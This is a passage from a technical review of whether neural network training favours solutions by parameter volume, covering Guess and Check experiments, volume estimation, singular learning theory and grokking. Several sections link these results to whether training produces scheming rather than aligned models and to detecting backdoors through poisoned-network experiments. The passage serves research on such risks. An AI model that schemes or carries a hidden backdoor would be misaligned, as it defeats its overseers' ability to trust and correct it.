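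Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a further problem with how the original experiment initialized SGD. They trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With every initial weight drawn between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and Guess and Check 82.8%. With the smaller initial weights that engineers normally use, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and Check did not improve, because rescaling a layer of this ReLU network never changes its classifications. Large initial weights produce very confident outputs, so once the network classifies every training image correctly, the loss is tiny, the gradients nearly vanish, and learning nearly stops. This leaves the decision boundary close to the training images. With smaller initial weights, SGD keeps moving the boundary away from them and ends with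 a larger margin (the distance an image could move before the network's classification changed).

Peleg and Hein conclude that the solutions SGD finds occupy only a small part of the volume with no training errors. They also started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found. These networks already fit the training data perfectly, but in almost all cases further training made them more accurate on unseen data.

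They then varied the network's width and depth to separate the effects of SGD from those of the architecture. Wider networks generalised better under SGD but not under Guess and Check, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers worsened generalisation under Guess and Check and either worsened it or didn't improve it under SGD, so they attribute the harm to the architecture. They don't claim that depth hurts in general, because these training sets were tiny.

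This result seems to conflict with the close match between SGD and the Gaussian process, probably in part because the two experiments used different tests of what fits the data. Guess and Check accepts any network whose outputs fall on the right side of the boundary, however narrowly. The Gaussian process with squared-error loss favours outputs near +1 or −1 on every training image, which rules out most of the solutions that only just fit. It was also trained on 10,000 images instead of 16, and Mingard and colleagues found a stronger correlation as they increased the training set from 1,000 images to 20,000. Volume therefore seems to predict which solutions SGD finds better among those with low loss than among all those with no training errors. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because when Peleg and Hein stopped well-initialised SGD after a single pass through the data,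 its rescaled losses were similar to those of Guess and Check, but its test accuracy at a given loss was still higher.

### What random solutions can learn in theory

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved that Guess and Check generalises when a narrow network could have produced the labels. The proof relies on redundancy in the learner's weights. Suppose the labels come from a "teacher" network with 100 inputs, one hidden layer of 5 neurons and one output. The learner, or "student", is the same except that it has 1,000 hidden neurons. Each weight can take 256 values, one of which is zero, and for simplicity there are no threshold terms. The student computes exactly the teacher's function if five of its neurons copy the teacher's weights and the outgoing weights of the other 995 are zero. This fixes 1,500 of its 101,000 weights.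 The remaining 99,500 can have any values, because they feed neurons that don't affect the output.

A random student thus matches the teacher with a probability of at least 256^(−1,500), or 2^(−12,000). A function that required an exact value for every weight would have a probability of 2^(−808,000). Even though each weight is uniformly random, functions that depend on few weights occupy far more volume.

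The number of training examples needed follows from a short argument. If a random network matches the teacher with probability p, Guess and Check expects to try at most about 1/p networks before it stops. A network that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs passes n random examples with a probability of at most about e^(−εn). Among 1/p candidates, all such networks are likely to fail once n exceeds

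ln(1/p) ÷ ε

by a modest amount. In the example, ln(1/p) is about 8,300, so roughly 83,000 examples are enough for an error below 10%. The calculation depends much more on the teacher's size than on the student's.

Continuous weights complicate the argument, since a random real number is never exactly zero. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) address this by requiring the small network to keep almost the same outputs when its weights change slightly, so that a whole region of larger networks computes nearly the same function. For a teacher of width w and depth d and a student of width W and depth D, their upper bound on the error after n examples is proportional to wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors. They also allow for an adversary who alters some of the training labels, which the student has to reproduce, though it can still be right almost everywhere else.

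These theorems show that volume alone can be enough for good generalisation. They don't show that SGD follows volume, and in at least one setting it provably does not. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied how to recover a table of numbers from fewer measurements than it has entries. This is possible because the table has low rank, meaning that all its rows are combinations of a few patterns. The learner represents the table as a product of matrices, much like a network without activation functions. As the matrices get wider, Guess and Check deteriorates until it does no better than a random draw that ignores the data, although gradient descent is known to recover the table well. In the linear case, this happens because each entry of the product is a sum of many random terms. With enough terms, the entries behave like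 independent random numbers, so measuring some of them gives no information about the others.

Greater depth has the opposite effect. Alexander and colleagues proved that, with no activation function and suitably normalised weights, Guess and Check improves with depth until it recovers the table perfectly. Their result is consistent with that of Buzaglo and colleagues, whose guarantee also weakens as the student gets wider, though slowly.

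### Measuring the volume around one network

Guess and Check would never finish for a network of realistic size. Researchers can instead start from a trained network and measure how much of the surrounding parameter space contains networks that behave similarly. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) move away from the trained parameters in a straight line until the behaviour has changed by more than a chosen threshold, then repeat this in other directions. The neighbourhood is every point they can reach this way without crossing the threshold, so it excludes similar networks that lie beyond a crossing. Mathematicians call such a shape a star domain, because a straight line from the centre to any point in it stays inside.

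If r(u) is the distance to the edge in direction u, and the network has n parameters, then

volume = (surface area of the unit sphere ÷ n) × average of r(u)^n

In two dimensions, this is like adding up thin slices of a pie, where each slice's area grows with the square of its radius. Scherlis and Belrose took the basic method from Huang and colleagues, who had measured regions of low training loss, but prefer to set the threshold on the KL divergence, which measures how much one network's output probabilities differ from another's.

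What the volume means depends on whether the neighbourhood is defined by loss or by KL divergence. A loss neighbourhood contains nearby networks that score well on the data, even if they give different answers elsewhere. A KL neighbourhood contains networks that behave like the one at the centre on a given set of inputs, whether or not that behaviour is correct. It is more compact and easier to measure, and its centre always has a divergence of zero. But it can only separate two solutions if they behave differently on some of those inputs.

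Sampling directions evenly gives an estimate of the volume that is correct on average but almost always far too small. With a million parameters, a direction in which the edge is 1% further away contributes about 10^4,300 times as much (1.01 to the power of a million) to the average. So a few long directions account for nearly all the volume, and a sample of a thousand directions will almost certainly miss them. Scherlis and Belrose compare this to estimating the volume of a needle or a pancake from its width in random directions. In tests on real networks, this estimate fell short by millions of orders of magnitude, and more samples would not have helped much.

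Their remedy is importance sampling, which means sampling more often from directions in which the neighbourhood is likely to extend far, then correcting for the oversampling. They draw a random direction u and multiply it by a matrix P, which stretches some axes and shrinks others while leaving volumes unchanged, to get a vector v. The term in the average becomes r^n ÷ |v|^n, where r is the distance to the edge in the direction of v and |v| is the length of v. Dividing by |v|^n corrects for oversampling the stretched axes. To choose P, they use the running average of each parameter's squared gradient that the Adam optimiser already keeps. The network is probably insensitive to a parameter whose gradients have been small, and the neighbourhood extends further along that parameter's axis.

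The researchers can compare different choices of P without knowing the true volume. By Markov's inequality, the estimate has at most a one in 10^m chance of being too large by m orders of magnitude, so a serious overestimate is practically impossible and the choice of P that gives the larger estimate is more accurate. To their surprise, using the full matrix of second derivatives did little better than uniform sampling on a small network, while using only its diagonal did much better.

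Some neighbourhoods have infinite volume. In a dataset of small handwritten digits, for example, several pixels are never used, so the weights attached to them can take any value without effect. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weight parameter space by the Gaussian distribution used to initialise the network. A neighbourhood's volume is then the probability that a randomly initialised network falls in it.

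For Pythia 31M, a small language model, Scherlis and Belrose estimate the probability of landing within 0.01 nats of the trained model at about one in 10^(3.6 × 10^8), a 1 followed by 360 million zeros. This corresponds to a description length of about 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 39 bits for each of the model's 31 million parameters, which is more than the 32 bits or fewer that computers commonly use to store a parameter. The excess might arise because the trained weights lie far from the usual starting values, or because the probability estimate is still too small. Scherlis and Belrose say it remains unclear how close their estimates are to the truth. The comparison between a schemer and an aligned model may depend on a difference of 20 or 100 bits, which no one could reliably find by subtracting two such estimates.

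Large differences are easier to see. Scherlis and Belrose trained two copies of ConvNeXt Atto, an image network with 3.4 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. They trained one normally and added a term to the other's loss that rewarded poor performance on a separate "poison" set, so that it still fitted the training data well but generalised badly. They measured volume using 1,024 held-out images and a threshold of 0.01 nats. For much of training the poisoned network had the larger volume, because the extra term was slowing its learning. Its volume fell below the normal network's at around 30,000 steps, when the losses on the held-out images and the poison set diverged sharply. It also had the smaller volume at the end of training, with or without importance sampling. The base-ten logarithms of the volumes were in the millions.

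The difference also appeared when they measured volume using only clean training images, on which the two networks behaved indistinguishably. The poisoned network's extra complexity could therefore be detected without inputs that revealed its bad behaviour. They hope that volume estimates will eventually help detect backdoors or scheming, but a poisoned image classifier is very different from a backdoored or scheming model.

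### Larger datasets lead to smaller volumes

The result with poisoned networks fits a common idea that large, flat regions of low loss contain the solutions that generalise well. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) tested a different kind of alternative solution, found by training on more correctly labelled data. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 60 of them, so it can be compared with a network trained on those 60 alone. The volume of each solution is the size of the region around it in which the loss on the 60 images stays below 0.1.

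The network trained on 60 images had by far the larger volume but only 67.5% test accuracy, against 97.7% for the other network. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10. Adding data shrank both volumes, but the worse solution's shrank faster and soon vanished, so the better solution became the larger. Poisoning, which means adding wrongly labelled images, had a stronger effect than adding correct data. Even about 3% of extra poisoned images noticeably reduced the volume of the resulting solution.

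These results support the volume hypothesis but undermine the idea that solutions with larger volumes generalise better. With only 60 images to fit, training found a solution in the large region and missed a much better one in a small region. So a developer who wants a particular solution can't assume that it has a larger volume just because it would behave better on new inputs.

On modular arithmetic and on a task of classifying points along a spiral, however, training on larger datasets sometimes ended at a solution with less volume than an available alternative. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be many similar small solutions whose combined volume is large. That would fit the hypothesis, which concerns combined volume, just as the prior of a class is the sum of its members' priors. This is possible, but they didn't count the small solutions, and the volumes varied about as much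 between random seeds as between datasets. They also used the simple estimator without importance sampling, and rely on the volume differences in image classification being much larger than the estimator's errors.

Modular arithmetic is also a standard example of grokking, where a network fits its training data early but generalises only after much more training. When Fan and colleagues extended training from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss hardly changed, the volume fell steadily and test accuracy rose sharply. Earlier research found that networks that grok this task learn a simple algorithm based on its cyclic structure. A solution can therefore be simple as an algorithm and still occupy a small volume. It can also take a long time to reach, so the solution developers get depends on when they stop training.

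### Strong and weak versions of the hypothesis

Under the strongest version of the volume hypothesis, training samples from the Bayesian posterior, so the chance of ending at any parameter setting depends only on its prior and its loss. Scherlis and Belrose think this is likely false for real networks, and they illustrate why with a bowl-shaped loss. Suppose the bowl curves four times as steeply along one axis as along the other. With a broad prior, the posterior would be half as wide along the steep axis as along the shallow one. Gradient descent, started from many random points, multiplies their spread after time t by e^(−4t) along the steep axis and e^(−t) along the shallow one. The ratio of the widths is then e^(−3t), which keeps falling instead of settling at one half.

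Adding the same amount of random noise in every direction would correct this. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics does so and in principle samples the posterior, but only after an unrealistically long time. SGD's random choice of batches also adds noise, but that noise is stronger in steep directions and doesn't have the same effect.

Scherlis and Belrose find a weaker version, the basin volume hypothesis, more plausible. A basin here is the whole region from which training leads to a particular area of low loss. Under this hypothesis, training may favour some parts of a basin over others, but it reaches each basin about as often as the basin's share of the initial distribution would predict. This is plausible because random initialisation places starting points in basins in those proportions.

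The claim that training picks solutions in proportion to their volume is, taken literally, close to true by definition. If training always flows to the bottom of the basin where it starts, the chance of reaching that bottom is the basin's share of starting points. But the experiments mostly measure the size of the low-loss area at the bottom, and a wide basin could have a tiny low-loss area. Estimating the chances of different solutions from these measurements therefore also requires assuming that large low-loss areas tend to have large basins around them.

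A formula in their appendix avoids that difficulty. For two low-loss regions A and B,

log-odds of A over B after training = log (volume of A ÷ volume of B) + log (density in A ÷ density in B)

The density of a region is the probability that training ends there divided by the region's volume. At the start of training every density is 1, so the density term is zero. The strong hypothesis implies that it is also zero at the end if the losses are equal. Scherlis and Belrose propose a restricted claim, that the density term stays smaller than the volume term for suitable choices of A and B. The accounts require only this restricted claim. If volume favours one solution by 50 bits and the density term favours the other by 10, the first solution is still favoured by 40 bits.

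The optimiser may affect the density term systematically. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that adaptive methods such as Adam partly undo the uneven mapping from parameters to functions, because they adjust step sizes to make changes in the network's behaviour more equal. That would reduce the advantage of functions with large volumes, and might explain why adaptive methods often generalise worse than plain SGD.

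### Feature learning, mixing time and path dependence

Much of the best evidence for the volume hypothesis comes from Gaussian processes, which omit feature learning, the process by which a real network changes its hidden layers during training to represent useful properties of the data. In the infinitely wide network that a Gaussian process describes, the architecture fixes the hidden layers' representation of the inputs in advance. Peleg and Hein object more broadly that the approximation requires infinite width and so "does not apply to practical networks".

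Mingard and colleagues can reply that only the Gaussian process in their comparison assumed infinite width. The networks they trained with SGD were finite and free to learn features, and the Gaussian process still predicted which functions they would reach. But the Gaussian process was already 98% accurate on those digits, so feature learning could add little. Feature learning matters a great deal in the matrix task of Alexander and colleagues, where the infinitely wide prior contains no information about the unmeasured entries, while gradient descent finds the few shared patterns that determine them. A reporter must pick out the right variables from a predictor's internal state, which could be more like finding such patterns than like telling odd digits from even ones.

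Another objection concerns mixing time, the time a random process needs before its state no longer depends on where it started. An ordinary sampler represents the posterior only after exploring the whole space many times, and no training run lasts nearly that long. Mingard and colleagues answer that SGD doesn't need to explore the whole space. If the volumes of different functions vary by many orders of magnitude, the sets of starting points that lead to them probably vary similarly in size, so SGD is likely to reach a function with a huge volume first. They compare this with RNA evolution, where random mutation tends to reach the shapes produced by the largest number of genetic sequences long before it could have tried all the alternatives. The argument is heuristic, and it requires large differences in volume, which were absent in their experiment with randomised labels.

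Path dependence is harder to dismiss. Training is path dependent if what a network learns early changes the probability that it later reaches one of several equally good solutions rather than another. Variation between runs doesn't establish this, since the results of an exact posterior sampler would also vary. If a network first learns a rough rule that already gives most answers correctly, the remaining errors may produce too little gradient to build a better rule from scratch. SGD would then patch the rough rule even if the better one has more volume. Carlsmith's worry that a model could lock in a schemer-like goal is a specific case of this.

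The experimental evidence is mixed. In Peleg and Hein's work, changing only the scale of the initial weights moved SGD's accuracy from 83.6% to 96.3%, so the starting point can matter a lot. Yet when SGD started from solutions found by Guess and Check, it reached about the same accuracy and loss as from ordinary random weights. But those networks had learned from only 16 images, and similar accuracy doesn't prove that they computed the same functions.

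Nearly all these experiments also train on a single dataset from the start. Developers train language models in stages, usually with reinforcement learning among the later ones, and each stage starts from the parameters the previous one produced. Later stages therefore don't start from a random sample of the initialisation distribution, and that random start was the main reason to expect training to reach each basin in proportion to its size.

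Scherlis and Belrose propose a more direct test, which is to measure the region of starting points from which training leads to the same behaviour, rather than the region around a trained network. The probability of drawing such a starting point from the initialisation distribution is almost exactly the probability that SGD produces that behaviour, so comparing the two regions would show how much the path taken in training adds to the effect of volume. They suggest that the training Jacobian, a matrix describing how small changes in the starting parameters alter the final ones, might make the measurement feasible.

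## Singular learning theory and the local learning coefficient

Scherlis and Belrose estimated the volume around one trained network at one threshold. Such an estimate doesn't show how the odds between two solutions change as the training data grow. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe built on algebraic geometry, gives a formula for that change. The formula depends on how fast the volume around a solution shrinks as the permitted excess loss shrinks.

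### Why neural networks are singular

Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models, in which different parameter settings always give different predictions and the loss around the best setting curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl. A model that lacks either property is singular. The usual reason realistic models are singular is that different parameter settings can compute the same function (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI Safety*).

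In a neural network, for example, swapping two hidden neurons, along with all their weights, changes the parameters but not the function. This produces separate copies of a solution, each of which could still sit at the bottom of its own bowl. Other changes produce a continuous set of equivalent solutions. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged, so the equivalent settings form a curve. The incoming weights of the unused neurons in Buzaglo and colleagues' student network can also be changed without affecting the output. The loss is constant along these curves and surfaces, so the solutions on them are not at the bottom of a bowl.

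### Defining the coefficient

Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameter settings near a solution whose loss is at most ε above the solution's own. For small ε, and provided the loss is smooth enough,

V(ε) ∼ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). The whole number m is the multiplicity, which has a weaker effect, and c is a constant. The loss is computed on the training data, so a parameter change that alters the network's behaviour only on other inputs counts as harmless.

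Two models, each with two parameters, show how λ can vary. In the first, the excess loss is w1² + w2². The parameter settings with excess loss of at most ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε. The area is proportional to ε¹, so λ = 1 and m = 1.

In the second, the excess loss is w1²·w2², with both parameters between −1 and 1. An example is a network with one hidden neuron and no activation function, which multiplies its input x by an incoming weight w1 and an outgoing weight w2. If the correct output is always zero, the network's squared error is proportional to w1²·w2². The error is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the zero-error settings form a cross along the two axes. The area with excess loss of at most ε is 4√ε + 2√ε·ln(1/ε). For small ε the second term dominates, which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

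| Permitted excess loss ε | Area for w1² + w2² | Area for w1²·w2² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.031 | 1.3 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00031 | 0.22 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000031 | 0.032 |

At a tolerance of one in a million, the cross has about 10,000 times the area of the disc. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) describes λ as the number of additional bits it takes to specify a setting with half the excess loss. Halving the tolerance halves the area of the disc, so specifying a setting there takes one more bit. For the cross it takes only half a bit more, because the area shrinks by a factor of about √2.

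In a regular model with d parameters, λ is always d/2. In a singular model it is never higher than d/2 and is often much lower. The steepness of the bowl affects only the constant c, not λ. The bowl 100·w1² + w2² has a tenth of the area of the first example at every tolerance, but its coefficient is still 1.

Exact coefficients are hard to derive. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) proves upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer and a range of smooth activation functions. One example is a network with one input, one output and ten hidden neurons that use swish, a smooth relative of ReLU, on a task where the right answer is always zero. Its coefficient is at most 1.75 at the point where all its weights are zero. The network has 20 weights, so a regular model of the same size would have a coefficient of 10.

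### The free energy formula

For a Bayesian learner with n training examples, a setting whose loss per example is ε above the solution's has its posterior weight reduced by a factor of e^(−nε). An excess well below 1/n therefore makes almost no difference, while an excess well above 1/n practically rules the setting out. So the total weight of the region around a solution with loss L is roughly e^(−nL) times V(1/n), which is proportional to e^(−nL) · n^(−λ) if m = 1. The free energy F is minus the logarithm of this weight:

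F ≈ nL + λ log n

Watanabe's full formula also has a term for the multiplicity, −(m−1) log log n, and a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. A lower free energy means more posterior weight, so for two solutions A and B,

log-odds of A over B ≈ n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n

If the losses are equal, the solution with the lower coefficient is more probable, and its advantage grows with the amount of data. The odds change because the region around each solution also includes settings that fit slightly worse. Each new example rules out more of these settings, and does so faster around the solution with the higher coefficient. The rule that data cannot change the odds between two classes of solution that fit it equally well applies when every member of each class has the same loss.

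Suppose A and B have the same loss and A's coefficient is lower by 5. With a million examples, the odds favour A by a factor of (10^6)^5 = 10^30, ignoring the remainder. That is about 100 bits, the same as the numerical advantage Carlsmith imagined for schemer-like goals.

Now suppose that B's loss is lower by 0.0001 nats per example but its coefficient is higher by 50. With a million examples, B gains 100 nats from its better fit and loses about 690 from its higher coefficient, so the learner overwhelmingly favours A. The two effects balance at about 8 million examples, and at 20 million B is ahead by more than 1,100 nats. Near the balance point, 1% more data shifts the odds towards B by a factor of about 1,800. A Bayesian learner can therefore keep a simple, slightly inaccurate solution for a long time and then switch abruptly to a more complex, more accurate one, which researchers call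 a phase transition.

The remainder is a serious limitation because it may be large, even though it doesn't grow with the data. A remainder of 69 nats would cancel the advantage of 10^30. It includes the steepness of the loss and how far the solution lies from typical initial weights. For Pythia 31M, Scherlis and Belrose estimated a description length of about 1.2 billion bits. Even with a coefficient of 1,000 and a trillion examples, λ log n is only about 40,000 bits, and published estimates of the coefficient for Pythia models are in the hundreds. Unless one of these estimates is badly wrong, the remainder makes up nearly all of the description length. The free energies of two solutions could then differ mostly in the remainder, which λ doesn't measure.

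The formula also assumes independent training examples. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), Urdshals, Lau and colleagues consider this reasonable for pretraining on separate chunks of text. They add that their framework does not yet explain what models gain from later stages such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### Estimating the coefficient by noisy sampling

For a large network, researchers estimate λ by letting the parameters wander around the trained solution. They use the Langevin method that Scherlis and Belrose discussed, which adds random noise to each step of SGD, and they also pull the parameters slightly back towards the solution to keep the sampling local. The estimate is

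λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled settings − loss of the solution)

The factor nβ sets how strongly the sampler favours low loss over random movement. If the volume grows as ε^λ, the average excess loss of the samples is λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ recovers λ. The estimate is lower for networks with more redundancy, because fewer random movements raise the loss and the average excess loss stays small.

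Urdshals and colleagues report that the method can be accurate for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices in turn and have no activation functions. The exact coefficients of these networks are known. For larger networks of other kinds, there is usually no exact value to compare with, and the estimates depend heavily on the sampler's settings. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, repeatedly estimated the coefficient of a single trained network, changing only the sampler's step size and the strength of the pull, and got estimates that varied by orders of magnitude. They conclude that comparing estimates is valid only when these settings stay fixed.

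For large language models, the estimates are even harder to interpret. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates for Pythia models, which have millions to billions of parameters, are unrealistic. The only theoretically justified value of β, 1/log n, gave unstable results, so they set nβ to 30. With that setting, an estimate of 100 means that the sampled networks' average loss was 3.3 nats above the trained model's. They typically gave the correct next token about one twenty-seventh of the probability that the trained model gave it. This increase in loss is too large to fit the definition of λ, which concerns tiny increases. The estimates may still track some kind of complexity, but they can't provide the difference of 5 or 50 required for the free energy formula.

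### Compressibility

Urdshals and colleagues looked for an independent check on such estimates. If many parameter changes leave a network's loss almost unchanged, it should be possible to store its parameters less precisely. They proved a version of this using a two-part code, in which a sender first transmits a model and then the data encoded with that model. For a suitable code, the extra length compared with knowing the true distribution is λ log n to leading order, the same as the penalty in the free energy. A less formal argument gives the precision needed to keep the excess loss below ε in a network with d parameters:

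bits per parameter ≈ (λ ÷ d) × log2(1/ε)

They tested this on Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using snapshots saved between training steps 2,000 and 90,000. For each snapshot, they rounded every parameter to one of a set of evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss within 0.5 nats. Snapshots with higher estimated coefficients needed more values. Over selected ranges of snapshots, a straight line explained about 98% or more of the variation. Another compression method, which replaces large matrices with products of smaller ones, was less closely related to the coefficient, and for the largest model the relationship levelled off late in training. Removing attention heads at random gave results too irregular to compare with the coefficient.

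The straight lines are weaker evidence than they seem, because almost any quantity that grew steadily through training would have correlated well with the required precision. Within each model, both the coefficient and the precision generally rise during training, and plotting the precision against the training step gives curves of similar shape. The sizes also don't match. For a network with 14 million parameters and a coefficient in the hundreds, the formula gives less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per parameter, whereas choosing between two values takes a full bit. The study therefore supports using the estimates to compare snapshots of one model, but it doesn't validate their absolute values.

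### Grokking

The theory may explain grokking. A Bayesian learner would prefer the solution that generalises if it has a lower coefficient than the earlier solution, which fits only the training data. Cullen and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 53, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 53. They trained networks with 1,024 hidden neurons and a squaring activation function from 100 random starts, and estimated the coefficient throughout training using only the training data.

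On average, the networks reached almost perfect training accuracy early, while their accuracy on held-out data remained poor. The estimated coefficient rose to a peak, then declined as held-out accuracy rose sharply. The change was therefore detectable from the training data, even though training accuracy barely moved. The total curvature of the loss, a common measure of sharpness, rose and fell with the coefficient until the networks had generalised. It then increased, while the coefficient kept falling until it levelled off.

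This divergence may help explain why Fan and colleagues found that volume shrank during grokking. Volume at a fixed threshold depends on steepness as well as on λ, so it can fall even as λ falls if the remaining directions get steep enough. However, the two teams used different networks and estimators, and nobody has measured both quantities in the same run.

Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for the coefficient, but these don't predict the drop. For p = 53 and 1,024 neurons, the formula gives about 80,900 for a generic generalising solution, while the upper bound for a memorising solution is about 27,100. These values aren't directly comparable, because the memorising formula holds the first layer fixed and counts only changes to the second. Cullen and colleagues also note that the generalising value would be lower if the trained network effectively used only some of its neurons.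 The evidence for a move to a simpler solution therefore comes from the sampled estimates. They add that the coefficient ranks solutions for a Bayesian learner, while the optimiser determines when the network moves from one to another.

### Changing which algorithm a network learns

Wang and Murfet tried to control which of two solutions a network learns. They trained small transformers to judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training data excluded every badly nested string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as "))((". Two rules therefore gave the right answer on every training example. Nested accepts only correctly nested strings, while Equal-Count accepts any string with equal numbers of each bracket. Testing a network on the excluded strings shows which rule it has learned, because Nested rejects them and Equal-Count accepts them.

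According to the free energy formula, raising the coefficient of one rule should make the other more likely. Wang and Murfet took 30 trained networks, ranging from those that followed Equal-Count to those that followed Nested, and measured how giving more weight to each training example would change each network's coefficient. Giving more weight to "almost nested" strings, which are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, raised the coefficient of Nested. Giving more weight to "almost equal" strings seemed to raise the coefficient of Equal-Count. These strings have two extra opening or two extra closing brackets, and closing brackets outnumber opening ones for more of their length. Both rules reject both kinds of string, so adding them to the training data doesn't give either rule a better fit.

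The researchers then trained 100 new networks on each of three datasets and tested them on the excluded strings. A score near 1 means the network learned Nested, and a score near 0 means it learned Equal-Count.

| Training data | Average accuracy on the excluded strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With more "almost nested" strings | 0.004 |
| With more "almost equal" strings | 0.497 |

With more "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. Both changes to the data moved the results in the predicted direction, but only the "almost nested" strings changed the coefficients as intended. Measured on the new datasets, Nested's coefficient rose with these strings and Equal-Count's stayed nearly the same. The "almost equal" strings lowered both coefficients, but lowered Nested's much more. The gap still moved in Nested's favour, but because Nested became simpler, not because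 Equal-Count became more complex. Wang and Murfet suggest that their method, which assumes very small changes to the data, may fail for larger ones.

This is the most direct evidence that the coefficient helps predict which of two equally good solutions SGD will find. It isn't conclusive, because the added strings are difficult cases for a network that has only partly learned a rule. They therefore also change the gradients early in training, which could steer SGD towards one rule whatever the final volumes are. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the link between SGD and the Bayesian posterior is a hypothesis, and they present their results as further support for it. Their method also requires networks that have already learned each of the two solutions.

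### Skalse's criticism

Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the perceptron proof, argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalise, because its main theorems describe what happens as the amount of data goes to infinity. With unlimited data, any reasonable learner that can represent the truth will find it. The puzzle is why neural networks do well after seeing a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, when countless functions still fit the data. To explain this, a theory has to identify which functions the parameter-function map favours and why those functions suit real data.

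A singular model does not necessarily have a helpful inductive bias. Suppose a model with parameters u and v computes u³·x + v·sin(1000x). If the true function is a straight line (v = 0), the learning coefficient λ is 1. If it is the rapid wave (u = 0), λ is 2/3, because cubing u makes small errors in it almost harmless. In Watanabe's theory, the expected error of Bayesian prediction after n examples is about λ/n, so this model needs fewer examples to learn the wave than to learn the line, which would be an unhelpful bias for most real problems.

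One reply is that the local version of the theory also makes a prediction about finite data. When solutions differ in loss, it predicts that a learner will move from simple ones to complex ones as examples accumulate. This only partly answers the complaint about infinite data, since the prediction leaves out the remainder, which matters most when data are scarce. Another reply is that researchers don't need to derive which solutions have low coefficients if they can measure the coefficients, as Wang and Murfet did for the two bracket rules.

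One could also answer Skalse by citing the link with description length, but this would mean conceding much of Skalse's point. Urdshals and colleagues explain that their code gives short descriptions to functions that are simple "according to the model's own implicit bias", meaning those that occupy a lot of parameter volume. The code doesn't identify those functions. A closely related problem, which Levine lists as open, is to prove that in a small network that performs modular addition, the solutions with the lowest coefficient all use the cyclic algorithm that researchers have found in trained networks. So even in this standard example, we don't know whether a low coefficient implies an algorithm that people would recognise as simple.

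### Levine's opposing staircases

Singular learning theory describes Bayesian learners, so even a complete account of which solutions have low coefficients might not tell us which solutions gradient descent selects. Levine (September 2026) calls whether the theory predicts this "a central open question". He proposes starting with deep linear networks, because mathematicians can solve both Bayesian learning and gradient descent there.

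A deep linear network learns the relationship between its inputs and outputs as a set of independent patterns, each with its own strength. For two matrices and suitable starting weights, the amount a of a pattern that the network has learned follows the equation

τ · da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where s is the pattern's true strength and τ sets the time scale. When a is close to zero its growth is slow, so the pattern seems absent for a long time. It then rises quickly and levels off at s. Starting from a = 0.001, a pattern of strength 1 is half learned after about 3.5τ, and one of strength 0.5 after about 6.2τ. If the strengths are far enough apart, the loss falls like a staircase, with a long flat stretch before the network picks up each new pattern.

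A Bayesian learner also goes through stages, but as the amount of data grows rather than as training continues. Each new stage has a lower loss but a higher coefficient. Levine's "opposing staircases" problem is to prove or refute that, during gradient descent, a measure of complexity likewise steps up each time the loss steps down.

The first difficulty is defining that measure. On each flat stretch the network is near a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others, but the LLC is defined only at a local minimum. Near a saddle, many settings have a lower loss than the saddle, so the volume with excess loss of at most ε doesn't shrink to zero as ε does. Levine suggests, as one candidate, counting only the settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. Someone would then have to calculate this quantity at each saddle and check whether it rises.

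A proof would connect the theory to gradient descent in one solvable case, but for solutions with different losses. Levine poses a separate problem about solutions that fit equally well. An agent learns to collect a coin that is always at the right end of a one-dimensional track in training, so "move right" and "go to the coin" work equally well there. If the policy is linear, the input encoding determines which rule the agent learns. For networks with a hidden layer of finite width, Levine lists the probability of learning each rule as unknown, even with only two hidden neurons.

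## Which prior the measurements support

Since random draws will never produce a reporter or a schemer, arguments about them borrow a prior that is easier to reason about and assume that training roughly follows it. Six candidates are common, and parity (whether an odd number of inputs are 1) shows how much they can disagree:

| Prior | What makes a function probable | Parity of seven inputs |
|---|---|---|
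| Uniform over functions | All functions are equally probable | 2^(−128), like any other function |
| Program length (Solomonoff) | A short program, however long it runs | Probable: one line of code |
| Program length with limits | A short program that finishes within a fixed time and memory | Probable: about seven steps |
| Running time (speed prior) | A short program that also finishes quickly | Probable |
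| Circuit size | A circuit with few logic gates | Probable: six gates |
| Volume | Many parameter settings of a given architecture that compute it | Very improbable in the simplified network that Mingard analysed |

The second prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, gives a function with Kolmogorov complexity K a probability of about 2^(−K). One version of the speed prior also divides each program's weight by its running time, so doubling the time halves the weight, as does adding one bit of length. The six gates in the circuit are XOR gates, which output 1 when exactly one of their two inputs is 1.

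### Three meanings of "simple"

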